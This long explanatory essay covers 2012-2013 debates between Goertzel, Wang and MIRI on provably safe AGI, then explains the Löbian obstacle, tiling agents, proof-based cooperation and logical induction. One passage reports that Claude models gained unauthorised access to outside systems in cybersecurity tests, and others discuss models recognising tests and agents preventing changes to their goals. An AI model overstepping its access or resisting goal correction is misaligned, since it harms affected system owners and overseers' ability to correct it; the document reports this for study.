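Goertzel also complained that people who demanded a "provably" safe AGI rarely explained what they meant by the word. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold. His best guess was that they meant an AGI whose safety follows from mathematics and assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute.

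Such a proof would have roughly this form:

1. The computer obeys our best current theory of physics.
2. The AGI's surroundings contain nothing that the proof has left out.
3. A precisely stated goal, G, captures what people mean by safety.
4. Therefore, an AGI with this design will stay safe, because it will never stray far from G.

Mathematicians can check whether the fourth line follows from the design and the first three, but they cannot use mathematics to check whether those three are true. Goertzel raised a doubt about each in his essay. Physicists sometimes revise their theories radically. The surroundings might contain a surprise, such as aliens waiting for us to become intelligent enough to eat. He admitted that this sounded outlandish, but thought the Scary Idea was just as speculative. And nobody knew how to turn the everyday notion of safety into a precise goal.

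He doubted that people could get to the fourth line anyway, at least for an AGI they could realistically run. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, a self-modifying AI that might keep its original goals through repeated rewrites. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some degree.

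Some useful proofs about a program are possible even when its behavior is unpredictable. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program's next move will be legal, even though nobody can say which move it will make, because the rules define a legal move exactly. So Goertzel's doubt about stating the goal is more serious than his doubt about predicting the machine. The institute came to agree with part of his complaint, and wrote in 2013 that proofs could not guarantee a real AI's safety.

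### Ideal reasoning and limited minds

Goertzel came closest to discussing decision theory when Muehlhauser asked him whether he rejected the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Muehlhauser said that if he wanted an AI to model reality as accurately as possible, he would use computable approximations of two ideals, Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory. Solomonoff induction is AIXI's method of prediction, which favours simpler hypotheses. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities to outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected value.

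Goertzel replied that the mathematical case for reasoning this way assumes a mind with unlimited computing power. His example was one of the axioms that the physicist Richard Cox used to justify probability theory. That axiom requires a reasoner to reach the same estimate by every line of reasoning.

Suppose a traveller wants to estimate the chance that a flight will be late, and knows the airline's record and the weather forecast. They get 25% if they start from the record and adjust for the weather, but 35% if they start from the weather and adjust for the record. With unlimited time, they could trace every implication of both facts and settle on one figure, but they have only a minute to decide. An AGI facing millions of such questions would also lack the time.

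Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can still approximate perfect probabilistic reasoning, and that science works better than faith because it comes closer to doing so. Goertzel objected that Muehlhauser was relying on faith too, because no theorem identified the best way for a mind with very limited resources to reason under uncertainty. OpenCog used probability theory, but only as one method among several.

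Goertzel had found a real gap, since a method that is best with unlimited time may be a poor guide when time is short. For example, a driver who has to brake within a second does better with a simple rule than with a partly finished calculation. The ideal method may still help people understand why a simple rule works and when it will fail, but that is a weaker reason to study it than a plan to build an AI by approximating it. In some of its 2013 workshops, MIRI worked on part of the problem Goertzel had raised by studying reasoners with limited knowledge.

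### Pei Wang and goals that change

Wang started from a different definition of intelligence. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) is an exchange of letters from that April about Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendation that the world speed up AI safety research and slow down AI capabilities research. Wang thought the recommendation was wrong, partly because it relied on a speculative idea of what AGI would be.

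Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, AIXI is not intelligent at all, because it has infinite computing power. He thought most of what Muehlhauser said about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS or to most other AGI projects.

On this definition, an AGI's goals can't be expected to stay as its designers left them. Wang's reasoning went roughly as follows:

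1. The designers give the AGI some initial goals.
2. It can't work out the best way to achieve them, so it derives further goals from what it currently believes will help.
3. Its beliefs come from its own experience, and some of them are wrong. The derived goals may therefore conflict with one another, and they don't follow logically from the initial goals.
4. Over time, the derived goals may come to matter more in its decisions than the initial ones.

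People change in a similar way. Someone may start saving money to buy a house and, 20 years later, care more about saving than about the house.

Wang concluded that two AGIs with the same design and the same initial goals could end up with very different goals. Designers could prevent this only by controlling everything an AGI experienced, which he considered practically impossible. So making an AGI moral would mostly depend on educating it, and people would learn how to educate it from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from children. He compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

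He thought even perfectly fixed goals would not make an AGI safe, because it could still do damage through ignorance when it met something new. Designers could guarantee safety by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources all at once, but then it would be an ordinary computer rather than an intelligent one.

Wang also explained why better mathematics would not change this. Logic and probability theory let people prove theorems within those theories, but "This AGI is safe" is a statement about the world, and such statements can have strong evidence but never a proof.

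### Muehlhauser's answers

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means to something else, would change with experience, but he expected its final goals to be stable. He quoted Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering them.

He did not think that education and Friendly AI were necessarily opposed. He found it most promising for an AI to learn human values and then work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. He conceded that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it "looks impossible right now", but in his experience, hard problems often look that way until somebody has a few key insights.

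Bostrom gave a reason for an AGI to protect its final goals, but he didn't show that it would be able to. The saver in the example might have wanted to keep caring about the house but not noticed the change. Protecting the goals is also useful only if they are good when the AGI starts. If Wang was right about how early AGIs would develop, much would depend on what they had learned by then.

The disagreement affects how useful the institute's theory could be. The institute wanted a decision rule that an AI would never choose to replace. Such a rule might help if goals drift only because designers don't yet know how to keep them stable. But if every intelligent system's goals must drift, as Wang believed, nobody will ever build a machine that the rule describes. In 2012 neither man could show which was true, and Wang ended the dialogue by leaving the question to later research.

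One reader responded to Wang's position by pointing out that people are often bad at raising children, even though children come with familiar drives and physical limits. If educating an AGI is even less certain, and no design can guarantee safety, the reader argued, that may be a reason to spend less on safety research, but it is hardly a reason to keep building AGIs. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, and that an AGI would only have to be as good as that. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

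Muehlhauser had pressed Wang on the same point. Wang had written that safety would come only from more research on all related topics, and Muehlhauser asked whether this applied to experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier to humans. Wang answered, without addressing the comparison, that nobody yet had the evidence or the arguments to ask others to slow their work down for safety.

### Would a superintelligence keep a stupid goal?

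Goertzel also expected goals to change, but his reason was that a highly intelligent system would drop stupid ones, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel said that Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" might be true in principle, "but who cares". The thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel cared about which combinations were likely in practice, and he expected intelligence and goals to depend closely on each other. If somebody built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi and connected it to the real world, he thought it would very probably end up doing something less idiotic.

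Muehlhauser could not see why a system would judge its own final goal to be stupid, since it would need some other goal to judge by. A reader added that pi was a poor example, as some people happily devote their lives to it. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument. He was imagining a system that could revise its top-level goals in response to experience, and he may well have been right that odd goals would rarely last in such a system. But ordinary goals can be dangerous too, such as making the AGI's owner as rich as possible, which is something many intelligent people already want.

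A more practical disagreement was about self-modification. Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over humanity and keep dangerous technologies in check. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that building one would probably require knowing how to keep an AI's goals intact while it rewrote itself. Goertzel saw no reason for this, because the AI didn't have to be designed for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would want to improve itself whatever its design, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

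Karnofsky had also doubted that a capable AI would rewrite itself, but he was thinking of tools that only gave advice. Goertzel thought that even an agent with great responsibilities would not need radical self-modification. If he was right, builders could avoid the problem that the institute was working hardest on.

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said that reason was "far weaker than intuition" on both sides. The institute's supporters felt sure that AGI would kill everyone, and he felt sure that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but each side could argue only that its prediction was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping other people's work takes an extremely strong argument or a lot of hysteria.

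### Experiments and theory

Goertzel's essay had proposed that researchers first build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot maids and assistants for scientists. They would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an AI nanny. Goertzel thought that delay would also do harm, since people were dying of diseases that AGI could help to cure.

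People who accepted the Scary Idea believed that one of the early systems might take off and destroy everyone before the study was finished. A second problem arises even if the early systems are harmless. Suppose an AI behaves well in 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, a million uses would still produce about 300 failures, and a single failure of a powerful enough AI could be a catastrophe.

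Even this modest conclusion requires the tests to resemble real use. They may not if the AI can recognize a test, or if the next version is much more capable. Wang's adaptive AGIs would be especially hard to test because they would keep changing after the tests.

People can use theory to study some cases that they could not safely test. For example, nobody had to build a causal decision theory agent to learn that rewriting itself would not help it against a predictor that had already scanned it. Theory can also help people identify a bad plan before they spend money on it.

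A theorem about agents that follow a certain rule doesn't show whether a particular machine follows it. OpenCog combined several methods of reasoning, and the goals in NARS shifted with experience. Goertzel and Wang could have accepted every theorem the institute proved and still denied that any of them applied to their systems. Muehlhauser told Wang that most of the open problems on his list could be studied without an AGI, and gave the example of finding out what humans want. That answer is fair for problems about people, but less convincing for problems about the internal workings of a machine that nobody has designed yet.

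### How the question stands in 2026

Neither OpenCog nor NARS led to the AI systems that companies now sell, but developers work in a way much closer to Goertzel's plan than to the institute's. They build a system, study its behaviour and use what they learn in the next one. No early system has taken off and killed everyone, and progress has been gradual enough for people to study many generations of models. The last part of the plan, in which humanity as a whole decides what to build next, has gone less well, because companies mostly make that decision.

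Wang's predictions have had mixed results. Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through training, which is more like education than like writing goals into a program. But Wang also expected that a system would be unintelligent if it was no longer able to learn. Most models learn nothing lasting after release, and today's models are still very capable, although they can adapt to new information within a conversation or task.

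Researchers outside the companies now run experiments too. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Experiments can themselves do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The company had already blamed such incidents partly on the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that earlier reports on its models had described this trait. So experiments had revealed the fault, but Anthropic had not managed to remove it.

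Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to argue from experiments that AI systems are safe. It concludes that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of current ones. It also lists limitations, including that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. These two problems also make tests of weak systems a poor guide to strong ones. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

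Three METR researchers then examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

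This supports the institute's old worry more than its remedy. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each improvement removes some of the reason for trusting them, and Goertzel's method has not yet supplied a better reason. But Jurkovic and colleagues found a lack of evidence about particular trained models, and theorems about ideal agents don't supply that evidence.

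## What is the Löbian obstacle?

Much of the mathematics that Goertzel and Wang doubted was about the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based AI has in approving a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in their 2013 draft on tiling agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* described the draft as about 20,000 words long and meant for mathematicians, or readers nearly as comfortable with mathematics. The obstacle follows in a few lines from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

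### Löb's theorem

Logicians usually state the theorem for Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a simple code turns any such string into a number. The claim that a proof of P exists then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. The theorem needs three symbols:

- **⊢ P** means that PA proves P. This is a statement about PA, made from outside it.
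- **□P** is a sentence in PA's own language, meaning that some number encodes a proof of P.
- **A → B** means "if A, then B".

Löb's theorem is: if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about it. Most mathematicians think everything PA proves is true, so they accept □P → P for every P. But PA itself can prove □P → P only when it can prove P.

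For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "PA never proves 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, PA can verify that it exists.
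2. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). PA can prove that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
3. ⊢ □A → □□A. PA can prove that the first fact holds.

It also uses a self-referential sentence S, which in words is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that for any P there is an S that PA proves equivalent to □S → P. Now assume ⊢ □P → P.

| Step | PA proves | Why |
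|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → P) | This is half of the equivalence that defines S. |
| 2 | □S → □(□S → P) | Apply facts 1 and 2 to step 1. |
| 3 | □S → (□□S → □P) | Apply fact 2 to the right-hand side of step 2. |
| 4 | □S → □P | By fact 3, □S already gives □□S. |
| 5 | □S → P | Combine step 4 with the assumption □P → P. |
| 6 | S | Step 5 is equivalent to S. |
| 7 | □S | Apply fact 1 to step 6. |
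| 8 | P | Combine steps 5 and 7. |

The argument works for PA and any other system that can encode its own proofs and for which the three facts hold, so designers can't avoid the obstacle by choosing better axioms for arithmetic.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action *b* only if it can prove that *b* achieves its goal. It must find a proof of *b* → G, where *b* stands for "the agent takes action *b*" and G for "the goal is achieved".

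Suppose the agent is a computer that controls the gates of a dam, and G is "the dam never overflows". It could build a faster replacement that reads more sensors. The replacement would have the same goal, follow the same rule and search for proofs in the same system. To approve it, the computer would have to reason as follows:

1. The replacement's code lets it take an action *b* only if it finds a proof of *b* → G.
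2. So for any action *b* that it takes, □(*b* → G).
3. So for any action *b* that it takes, *b* → G.
4. So the dam never overflows.

The third line relies on □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G). By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this for a particular action only if it can already prove *b* → G for that action. The computer might be able to do this for actions it has examined itself. But the replacement is useful because it will respond to readings that don't exist yet, in ways the computer hasn't examined, so the computer can't check every action in advance.

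The designers might add the missing step as an axiom stating that, for every action *b*, if the new system itself proves *b* → G, then *b* → G. Löb's theorem applies to the new system too, so it would prove *b* → G for every action, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. Every action would then pass the agent's test. If the axiom covered all sentences, the system would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

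Because of the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself. It would have the same trouble deciding whether to leave itself running until tomorrow, since tomorrow's version will also act on proofs that today's version hasn't seen. This is worse than the familiar problem that some safe changes can't be proved safe. Designers could live with an agent that turned down a few good changes for that reason.

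A human engineer who trusts that whatever PA proves is true can easily approve the replacement. The engineer is reasoning in a slightly stronger system than the computer, which suggests a way round the obstacle.

### Giving each successor a weaker system

Level 0 is PA. Level 1 is PA plus the axiom "if level 0 proves P, then P" for each sentence P. Level 2 adds the corresponding axioms about level 1, and so on. An agent can now approve a successor at any level below its own.

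| Agent's level | Levels whose proofs it can trust | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1 and 0 | Level 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Level 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Level 0 |
| 0 | None | None |

If the dam's computer starts at level 3, it can build a replacement at level 2. That replacement can build one at level 1, which can build one at level 0. The computer at level 0 has no axiom about the truth of its own proofs, so it can't approve any successor that reasons in PA.

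Each generation can also prove less than the one before. A level 1 agent can prove that PA is consistent, for example, but its successor can't. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but still a limited number. An agent that began at level 1,000 and rewrote itself every hour would run out of levels in less than six weeks. Its designers would have to set the number of rewrites at the start, when they knew least about how many it would need.

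So the levels don't produce the tiling agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

### An unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, in which all the agents use a single system, T. T has an extra symbol, κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for some whole number that T does not specify. T consists of PA plus this axiom for every property φ: if T proves φ(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1).

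An agent using T trusts the conclusions of T, but for one step fewer. The dam's computer now takes an action only if it can prove that the dam won't overflow for the next κ hours. Suppose building the replacement takes an hour, and the dam is safe during that hour. The computer can reason as follows:

1. The replacement will act only on a proof in T that the dam is safe for κ hours from when it takes over.
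2. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that the dam is safe for κ − 1 hours from then.
3. With the hour of building, this makes κ hours in all.
4. If κ is 0, there are no hours to guarantee.

So the computer can approve the replacement, which uses the same system T and can approve its own successor in the same way. The axioms are also safe to believe, because they are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they have no content. If they are true when κ is *n*, then anything T proves is true for *n*, so they are also true when κ is *n* + 1.

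The drawback is that T can never prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, then by taking φ to be "0 = 1", it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, so by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. The agent can therefore never rule out that its guarantee covers no time.

This does little harm when the goal is to avoid something, but much more when the goal is to get something done. Suppose the computer must make sure that somebody presses an alarm button within κ hours. If κ is 0, somebody must press it at once. The computer can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't leave the job to its replacement, however reliable the replacement is.

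Yet an agent that trusted its successors completely might never achieve its goal. Suppose the goal is only that a button gets pressed eventually. Today's agent can put off pressing it, because tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and today's agent believes whatever tomorrow's agent proves. Tomorrow's agent can put it off for the same reason, and so can every agent after it. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. It can arise in endless chains of systems that each trust the next. The chain may never produce a contradiction, because on any given day the button might still be pressed later.

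This example shows that a solution must allow enough trust for an agent to delegate, but not so much that a line of agents can keep delegating a job forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said their methods avoided the obstacle but only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. Their treatment of probability was very crude, and they left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it isn't certain of anything.

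### A system that knows its own probabilities

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that a consistent system of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could express "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. The probabilistic logic from the institute's November 2012 workshop still comes very close to defining truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described this result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

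Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ. The system's language also contains a symbol for P, so that it can express sentences about its own probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wanted the following to hold for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain of this. Some assignment of probabilities provably meets this condition while also obeying the ordinary laws of logic and probability.

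The probabilistic version of the liar's sentence shows how it works. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is less than 50%".

- If P(L) were below 50%, the system would be certain of this. It would then be certain that L is true, so P(L) would be 100%.
- If P(L) were above 50%, the system would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0%.
- So P(L) is exactly 50%. The system is certain that P(L) lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, and between any closer limits on either side of 50%. But it gives only a 50% chance to P(L) being below 50%.

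The system can give the probability of L correctly to any number of decimal places. Its only error is that it can't distinguish exactly 50% from a value infinitesimally below it, and that is enough to prevent the paradox.

The proof shows that such an assignment exists without giving a way to compute it. It also leaves a gap much like the one in the original obstacle. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later result posted on the Alignment Forum, no system of this kind can give positive probability to both its own coherence (obeying the laws of logic and probability) and a version of the reflection principle stated inside the system holding together. The system may well be coherent, but it has to be certain that either its coherence or the reflection principle fails, or both. An agent relying on a successor's probabilities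 would want to believe that both hold for the successor.

There may be a simpler way to use probability. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove for certain, and an agent might be satisfied that its successor's conclusions are right 99.9% of the time. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, but didn't show that such agents would go on to build successors like themselves. The first sketch of some basic results of that kind came in 2025, in *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. Its agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, and it covers several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT).

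### The agent that takes $5 instead of $10

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for agents that never build a successor. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Its program does the following:

1. Search for a proof of P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
2. If the search finds one, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

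The rule looks sensible, and the search seems bound to fail, since anyone who takes the $10 gets $10. But if P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent wouldn't take the $10.

So if P is provable, P is true. PA can establish this just from the agent's program, which means that ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. (If the search has to stop at some point, the argument needs a large enough limit and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

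PA hasn't proved anything false, and the agent has followed its program correctly. The fault is in using a logical "if" to compare actions. A person who wonders what would happen if they took the $10 wants to know about a choice they could make, even if they don't make it. Nate Soares wanted a theory of how a program should model itself returning an output that it won't return. Without one, an agent can reject a good option based on a proof that is valid only because the agent rejects that option.

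Contributors to the decision theory work found a partial fix, which they called "playing chicken". The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $10. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA proves only truths, no such proof exists.

This also rules out the spurious proof. The rules of the game let PA prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together with "if I take the $10, I get $0", this would immediately give a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore finds neither proof and takes the $10, provided its first search covers slightly longer proofs than its second.

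But the repair is uncomfortable, because it requires programming the agent to take any action, however harmful, that it proves it won't take. This is harmless as long as all the agent's axioms are true. If one of them is false, the agent might do something terrible because it had proved that it wouldn't. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the wider problems facing agents that must reason about themselves as part of the world.

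### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem makes a bad prediction fulfil itself in the $5 and $10 problem, but it can also make a good prediction fulfil itself in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before making a single move.

Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates with copies of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own, so if two people write the same strategy slightly differently, their programs will defect against each other.

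FairBot depends on what the opponent does instead of how its code looks. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots appear to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Then:

1. From the two programs, ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B.
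2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so both programs cooperate. Therefore ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A and B.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument still works if the two programs are written in different languages, or even use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common. If PA proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

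FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, it scores 50 when it could have scored 70. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
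|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates, scores 50 | Defects, scores 30 | Cooperates, scores 50 | Cooperates, scores 50 |
| PrudentBot | Defects, scores 70 | Defects, scores 30 | Cooperates, scores 50 | Cooperates, scores 50 |

PrudentBot has to search for the extra proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. So PrudentBot needs a second level of trust, much like the dam's computer.

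Barasz and colleagues also explained that no program can do best against every opponent, because anyone can write an opponent that punishes some arbitrary feature of another program. One example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both sensibly defect against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the programs' searches might take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues had shown that a better approach to decision theory was possible, but not that it was practical.

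### Reasoners with limited resources

FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that gives up after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do against each other. All of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Most expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect, but the programs cooperate if *k* is large enough.

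This follows from a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose a system can prove, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The system can then prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f* grows fast enough. Critch expected that growth faster than the logarithm of *k* would be enough in a system that can check its own proofs efficiently.

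The result supports cooperation between agents, but it also implies that being finite is not enough for real agents to escape the obstacle. If a system could prove, for every *k*, that its own short proofs of *p*(*k*) are reliable, it would prove *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, whether or not *p*(*k*) was true.

Critch's theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold. Levine lists this as an open problem, and asks mathematicians to prove that one specific proof system meets a condition the theorem requires, then calculate how large *k* must be. Until somebody does, nobody can tell whether a computer could finish the search that two such programs would need.

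In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked with a specific system and checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The results show that two bounded FairBots cooperate. They also settle an open problem about what happens when a bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, a bot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

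Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and its mirror image, the trusting program, cooperates, whatever the limit on their searches. With the payoffs above, FairBot scores 70 and the trusting program 10. Two trusting programs also do badly against each other. If their search limits are large enough, both defect, because this time Löb's theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

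Duclaux and colleagues couldn't settle every pairing, for a reason that also applies to successors. An agent might try to trust its successor only for proofs of up to *n* symbols. For any particular *n*, the agents' proof system can prove that it contains no proof of a contradiction within *n* symbols, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. But logicians have shown that the length of this consistency proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still open whether about *n* symbols are enough. If the proof has to be much longer than that, an agent with a fixed limit couldn't certify a successor with the same limit.

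### Logical induction and the limits that remain

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and co-authors at MIRI took a different approach with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. As Levine explains, it treats each statement like a stock whose price is its probability. Prices change from day to day as a slow process proves new theorems. The defining condition is that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits.

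Suppose the market kept pricing a certain kind of statement at 30 cents, and 90% of such statements turned out to be true and paid a dollar. A trader could keep buying them and grow rich without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way forever, so they must eventually rise.

Garrabrant and co-authors proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future judgement. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement about 90% or more today. This resembles the step the dam's computer couldn't take. A logical inductor can take it because it treats its later opinion as strong evidence rather than a guarantee.

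This is probably the most satisfying answer so far to the problem of self-trust, but its guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can tell in general how long that will be. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. To approve a successor, an agent must judge what the successor will do, which takes more than good opinions about mathematics. Demski and colleagues were still working on that part in 2025.

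Researchers still treat the original obstacle as a limit on what a self-improving system can certify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents it alongside Rice's theorem, a related limit from the theory of computation. Under that theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

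A cautious agent could cope with Rice's theorem by rejecting every change it was unsure about. A proof-based agent can't overcome the Löbian obstacle this way, because it would have to reject even replacing itself with an exact copy.

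## Do agents that act on proofs tell us anything about real AI systems?

Nobody at MIRI expected a real AI to prove a theorem before every action. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky wrote that the draft's contents were very far from how a realistic AI would work. But he thought a self-improving AI would need something like proof when it rewrote itself. Machine-learning researchers doubted that it would need proof even then.

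Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued about this with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, at a meeting on 27 October 2013. Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. The edited transcript is 62 pages long.

MIRI also published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, but the final version includes Yudkowsky's own wording because he felt the draft expressed several of his views poorly. Steinhardt holds that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky holds that a Friendly AI will need sound probabilistic reasoning, so he wasn't defending a machine that ran on logic alone. He also holds that its programmers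 must be able to read its goals, and that it would not be enough to observe that its past behaviour had seemed nice.

Steinhardt also denied that AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He doubted that designers had to build safety in from the start, and thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a system.

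### Which parts of an AI would need proofs?

In 2013, nobody could follow in detail how the best image-recognition programs reached their answers. Amodei doubted that using such a program as one component would make an AI dangerous. The component might misidentify things, but he expected the AI to understand the component's limitations, and perhaps to build similar components. He asked at what level of processing designers had to start worrying about the system's goals.

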